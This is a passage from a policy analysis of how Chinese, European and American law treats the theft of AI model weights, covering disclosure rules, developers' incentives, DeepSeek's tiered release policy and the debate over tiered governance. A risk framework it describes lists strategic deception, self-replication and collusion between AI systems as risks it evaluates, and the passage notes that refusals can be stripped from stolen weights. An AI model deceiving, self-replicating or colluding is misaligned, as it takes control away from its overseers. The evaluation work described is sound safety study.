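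Signatories commit to protecting a model against theft and unauthorised access or release throughout its life. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the code also covers physical security and insider risks. Each signatory must state which attackers its defences are meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outsiders who are not working for a state. SL3 is meant to stop almost the same attackers. The code's appendix lists measures for unreleased weights, including a register of every device and location that stores them, encryption, limits on the people and software with access, background checks and independent security reviews. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim.

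The code is also clearer than Chinese law about what a company must do after a theft. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as someone copying weights out of the company, within five days. China sets a four-hour reporting deadline for some incidents, but a theft of weights alone may not trigger it.

Two exceptions narrow the European protection. Signatories to the code need not apply its security commitment to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. As open-weight models improve, more closed models will qualify. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the binding law might not cover a theft from the training cluster, even though the code covers a model's whole life. China's generative AI measures have a similar gap.

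The public may see little of how a signatory protects its weights. METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, drafted a template for developers' safety frameworks. METR quotes the code as calling for only a high-level description of how a company assesses and reduces risk, and interprets this to include how the company will meet the security commitment. The template marks which items come from the code and which from California's law, so a developer can use one document for both.

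Another European text, ETSI EN 304 223, applies to AI models and systems of all sizes. ETSI, a European standards body, based it on a British government code. It calls on developers to keep an inventory of their assets, separate their development environments, and protect confidential weights and training data in proportion to the risk. It covers weights more directly than GB/T 45654-2025 does, but both are voluntary. ETSI did not write it as a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so a provider that follows it must still show that its security is adequate under Article 55.

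### American rules on disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by anyone inside or outside the company. No Chinese rule in force refers to unreleased weights as specifically.

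The statute lets the developer decide what its framework contains, with no minimum for encryption, access or testing. The company may also withhold details from the published framework to protect its trade secrets or security. But it must follow what it has written. If the framework promises two-person approval for every copy of the weights and managers ignore that promise, the Attorney General can seek a penalty even if no theft has occurred. The law could therefore discourage ambitious commitments, since each one adds to what the company must comply with. Public criticism of weak frameworks is the main pressure on developers to promise more.

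SB 53 contains little about theft itself. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Stolen weights count as such an incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A developer would not have to report under this provision if a criminal group copied an unreleased model and kept it without causing such harm.

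New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the state legislature passed in 2025 made the theft of weights a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if it caused no injury. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the Act much closer to California's law, but it still has a shorter reporting deadline and a higher penalty for repeat violations.

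At federal level, Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about their training plans, their physical and cyber defences, and who owned and possessed the weights. President Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information from industry. The order required no particular safeguard, so a company with weak defences could have complied by reporting them accurately. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

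Another US federal rule resembled what MOFCOM now proposes. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May it announced that it would rescind them, just before most of the requirements were due to apply.

No American law requires AI developers to meet RAND's security levels or a similar benchmark. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards and what lessons they could offer for AI security. It considered a government-enforced standard as one model.

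### One model under several laws

The foreign rules refer to models or weights more directly than Chinese law does, but they apply to far fewer companies. China's Article 23 covers every network operator in the mainland, regardless of its revenue or the size of its models. The United States has no general federal law requiring every company to secure its network. An American developer below the thresholds in the state laws might therefore leave its weights unprotected without breaking any AI-specific rule, although contracts or industry rules could still require it to protect them. Europe's closest counterpart to China's general duty is the NIS2 directive, which applies to listed sectors such as cloud services and data centres.

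The penalties differ even more. Chinese authorities can normally fine a company at most 2 million yuan for poor security under the Data Security Law. The European maximum under Article 55 is always at least €15 million, or roughly 120 million yuan at about eight yuan to the euro. That is close to the estimated 130 million yuan cost of the successor's training run. These fines are maximums, though, and the Commission has to keep the fines it imposes proportionate.

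The example company's successor model, at about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, is above the European threshold. If the company offered the model in the EU, Article 55 would require it to protect the model unless it persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk. California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶, so their rules would impose no duties on the company for this model even if its revenue were high enough.

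If the engineer copied the successor model a month before launch, while the company served only Chinese users, none of the foreign rules would apply. The company would still have to answer to the Chinese authorities under the general duties in network and data law. If the same theft happened at an American laboratory with a model of the same size, neither state's frontier AI law would require the laboratory to protect the weights or report their loss.

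## Whether a specific duty is needed: company practice, incentives and open release

A specific duty to protect weights would matter only if it changed what developers do, and there are two reasons to doubt that it would. Convergence Analysis argued in 2024 that laboratories already protect their closed models for commercial reasons. Many Chinese developers also publish their weights, so there is little reason to steal them.

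### Commercial motives and other people's losses

Convergence Analysis argued that legislation is unlikely to change leading laboratories' approach to security much, because they have the money and specialists for good security and a strong interest in protecting their competitive advantage. It also doubted that governments could enforce a duty, because agencies have rarely had the resources for thorough security audits and have mostly fined companies after an incident, and because a frontier laboratory's defences are harder to evaluate than an ordinary company's. Convergence Analysis acknowledged, however, that a regulator would have only a few laboratories to monitor.

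The main objection to relying on companies' own incentives is that a company bears its commercial loss from a theft, but not the damage the thief does with the model. Convergence Analysis notes that outsiders could run a stolen model and strip out its trained refusals, and that the state would lose the control it has over a closed model through regulating the company that runs it. It still concludes that the incentives of laboratories and regulators are well aligned. Both want the weights kept secret, but they would not spend the same amount to protect them.

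Suppose the example company estimates a 10 percent chance each year that its unreleased successor model will be stolen, and better controls would cut this to 4 percent for 10 million yuan a year. If a theft costs the company the full 130 million yuan it spent on training, the controls save it an average of 7.8 million yuan a year (0.06 × 130 million), which is less than they cost, so the company does without them. If the thief would also cause 400 million yuan of damage to other people through fraud and hacking, which would not appear in the company's accounts, the controls prevent an average total loss of 31.8 million yuan a year (0.06 × 530 million), more than three times their cost. The probabilities and the damage figure are invented.

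A large enough fine can make up the difference. In this example, the controls would be worth their cost only if the company expected a fine of at least about 37 million yuan after a theft. The normal maximum fine for poor security under the Data Security Law is 2 million yuan.

Developers also have the strongest commercial motives to guard against the thieves who pose the least danger to everyone else. A rival that copies a model may take many of the developer's customers while doing the public little harm. If a criminal group uses the model for fraud, the developer loses no customers and may never notice.

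Company practice only partly supports the incentive argument. OpenAI and Anthropic have as much to lose as any developer, yet security reviews reportedly placed them at or below SL3, RAND's level for stopping organised criminals and insiders. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that both companies announced on the same day in December 2026 that they would slow down to strengthen weight security and alignment. No law is reported to have forced them to, which supports Convergence Analysis's argument, but the decision also suggests that they no longer considered their existing protection good enough. In China, ByteDance had strong commercial reasons to protect its training jobs, yet an intern it later sued interfered with them for about ten days, by his own account.

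### DeepSeek's open database

The best-known security failure at a Chinese AI laboratory came to light in January 2025, when the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open one of DeepSeek's databases without a password. The database contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats, secret keys and technical details of DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek quickly fixed the flaw after Wiz disclosed it, according to IBM's *DeepSeek 的崛起引发重要的安全对话*.

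Wiz did not report finding model weights. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its main models, so a thief would have gained nothing by stealing them. The keys were potentially more serious because an intruder might have used them to reach other systems, including ones that held unpublished work.

The case weakens the claim that a leading laboratory can be relied on to secure its systems, since putting a password on a database takes almost no effort. It also raises doubts about a new duty. Chat logs are the asset that Chinese law protects most strictly, yet the threat of fines of up to 5 percent of turnover did not prevent the exposure. A duty to protect weights would probably achieve little unless somebody checked compliance before an incident.

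### What companies promise and publish

Many developers outside China have publicly committed to protecting model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and lists weight security among their common components. The twelve include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese developer. At least one Chinese company has made a similar promise. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, agreeing to invest in safeguards that protect unreleased weights from intruders and insiders.

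In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments issued by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. The following month, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The commitments include safety testing, data security and infrastructure security. Infrastructure presumably includes the servers that hold model weights. However, the commitments are voluntary, and no authority can fine a company for breaking them.

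Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy on AI safety, have written a more detailed framework for frontier risks. The laboratory applied it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven risks:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research and development outside human control
- strategic deception
- self-replication
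- collusion between AI systems.

It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February. The website, run by AI45Lab, lists the project's main pillars as a structured risk framework, evidence-based evaluation and continued monitoring.

These methods measure what a model can do or tends to do. They could help a company decide which weights need the most protection, and the self-replication tests are directly relevant to keeping weights inside the company. But no test of a model's behaviour can show whether an engineer can copy the weights.

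Chinese companies have published few results even from tests of this kind. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released in recent years. The companies had published safety test results for only 3.6 percent of them, or about 31 models, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

That figure measures disclosure, not security. A company could publish every test result and still leave its weights on an open server. The figure also doesn't show how much testing companies do. In 2025, a source told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks internally (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*). Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no safety evaluations in the documentation for V3.2, which DeepSeek released later, but acknowledged that outsiders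 could not know whether the company had done any.

Weight security is even harder to judge from outside, because companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid this problem. A legal duty could require such reports, which companies have little commercial reason to volunteer.

### What remains to guard after an open release

The second objection is correct for weights that anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for tiered release, accepts that nobody can contain weights once the developer has published them. A theft shortly before a planned release may not matter much either. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, so somebody who stole them on launch day would have had them 11 days early.

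Weights are only one part of what a developer owns. *Beyond Release* (2025) treats weights, training data and training code as separate components that a developer can release or withhold. DeepSeek is the best-known open-weight developer in China, yet Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found no information on how the company acquired its training data. Competitors would still have reason to steal DeepSeek's data and methods, even though its weights are open.

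How much a thief gains from an unreleased checkpoint depends on how the developer made the published model safe. If the developer only trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, an earlier checkpoint offers little extra, because such guardrails are, according to Transformer, trivial to remove from open weights. An earlier checkpoint offers more if the developer removed a dangerous ability altogether, since the checkpoint may still have it. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

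One way to limit a model's cyberattack abilities is to leave material on cyberattacks out of the training data, which the founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI favours. If the developer does this from the start, no checkpoint learns the abilities from that material. Removing them from a finished model leaves them in the previous checkpoint, so a thief who takes that file still gets a model that has them.

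The timing of a theft can matter for similar reasons. Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. Someone who stole the weights during that period could have used the model to attack organisations that had not yet fixed the flaws.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes a machine-learning engineer at Z.ai who gave a further reason not to worry about open release. The engineer said that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States, which has it, already has stronger models. Webster similarly notes that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The need for hardware limits how many thieves could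 do serious harm, but anyone able to steal weights from a well-defended laboratory is more likely than most to have such resources. Smaller attacks also need less computing power. CrowdStrike, a security company, said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

CrowdStrike's finding also suggests that stealing an ordinary closed model would add little danger, since attackers can already download a capable one. Theft would endanger the public most if the stolen model were clearly stronger than any available for download.

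### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek drew much the same distinction in a policy summary it published on 3 December 2026. The 12-page document covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek compares each model with others in each risk area and assigns it to one of three tiers. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* and 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, give these conditions:

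| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against the red lines, strict mitigation and committee approval; staged release considered |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | As a rule, no publication unless the analysis shows a safety margin that DeepSeek has recorded internally; committee approval |

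Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters that protect its own online service, because downloaded copies do not include them. An ethics committee of at least seven people from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams must approve the release of weights at L2 and above. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

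The policy treats publishing weights and offering a model online as separate decisions. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that DeepSeek could therefore approve a model for its website or API and still refuse to publish the weights. Weights that the company considered too dangerous to publish would then be on servers that handle requests from the public.

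Press accounts of the policy describe how DeepSeek tests and approves models, but mention no measures against theft. DeepSeek may still have such measures, since a company may leave its security rules out of a public summary. Either way, the policy is voluntary. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports that DeepSeek calls it an internal framework, and 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such commitments when they conflict with commercial interests. Actualno reports that DeepSeek bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a model has crossed one.

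Because the tiers depend on other companies' models, a model can move to a lower tier without changing. An L3 model drops to L2 once the frontier moves past it, and to L1 once somebody publishes a stronger one. Its weights may therefore need exceptional protection for only about a year, not much longer than the six to 12 months RAND allows for introducing the SL3 controls.

### Is China moving towards tiered release?

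Other Chinese developers are withholding weights. According to Ding and Anderson, Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, after the government proposed export controls on some AI technology. Safety may not have been the only reason. Alibaba had already kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sold access to it. Cheung and Wang also cite Chinese press reports of a January 2026 dispute between technical staff, who wanted to publish all weights, and managers, who cared more about revenue. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed.

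Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in August 2026, argue that Beijing is converging on "tiered governance". Basic models would remain free to publish, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. Their main example is a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made in May, at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. It has three tiers:

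- **Basic and general-purpose technology:** developers file it with the authorities.
- **Strategic and frontier technology:** export controls and a security assessment apply.
- **Core technology affecting national security:** developers in principle do not publish it, or do so only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers would be barred from publishing, such as those whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. By late July, the state broadcaster was explaining tiered control to a general audience through a commentary account it runs.

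Webster, also writing in August, thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. He notes that Xi Jinping's July speech called for open source but also for security and controllability, and that Chinese policy has long insisted on both. He infers that the authorities saw no unacceptable risk in models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, because they could have stopped the releases. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could plausibly change their minds, but that fear of dissidents using open models is unlikely to. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego made a similar prediction to Shen (2026): China may decide that open models are too dangerous to release as they approach the cyber and biological risks of the leading American ones.

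Cheung and Wang acknowledge that scholars and official media are still discussing tiered governance and that it has not reached legislation. They differ from Webster mainly in how much they infer from that discussion. Events since August have partly supported both accounts. MOFCOM's draft export rules of October separate prohibited, restricted and unrestricted technology, much as Chen's proposal would, but would give automatic licences to first open releases of restricted models. Beijing therefore seems to be building a tiered system without having decided to close the strongest models. In November, according to Ding and Anderson, the state planner said that it was speeding up new safety standards and that China intended to build security measures into the development process. It did not say whether the standards or measures would include protection against theft.

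### Guarding a model that nobody may download

If a developer withholds a model because publishing it would be dangerous, theft of the weights can cause the harm the developer was trying to avoid. The thief can run the model without filters or monitoring, and can publish the weights. Pre-release review protects the public only while the weights stay secret, so weight security matters more as China's developers withhold more models.

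Commercial motives to protect a model do not always grow with this risk. Alibaba sells access to a closed model, so it has a strong reason to guard the weights. The incentive argument is weakest when a company considers a model too dangerous even to offer online, because the company then earns nothing from it directly. The model may still be useful for research, but its theft would cost the company no sales and might cause the public great harm.

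Keeping the most sensitive models in China could also create more places to steal them from. Cheung and Wang explain that government, financial and military users want their own copies of the weights so they can run models offline and train them on classified data. If 20 organisations each kept a copy, a thief could pick the one with the weakest security, and the developer's controls would protect only the copies on its own servers. Each organisation would have a general duty to secure its network, but the level of security required would depend on how it had graded its system.

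DeepSeek-style tiers could nevertheless make the existing duties stricter in practice. Suppose the example company adopts them, and its committee decides not to publish the successor because the model could help criminals attack hospitals and power companies. The training cluster is still graded level 2 under the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, on the assumption that a theft would mainly harm the company. The committee's finding contradicts that assumption, and a police reviewer who saw the finding could reject the grade and insist on level 3. The finding could also help the authorities argue that the weights are important data.

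But no rule in force requires the company to send the committee's finding to the police or to regrade the cluster because of it. The committee also decides only when the model is nearly ready for release. By then, checkpoints with much the same abilities could have been on the cluster for weeks, protected only by passwords.
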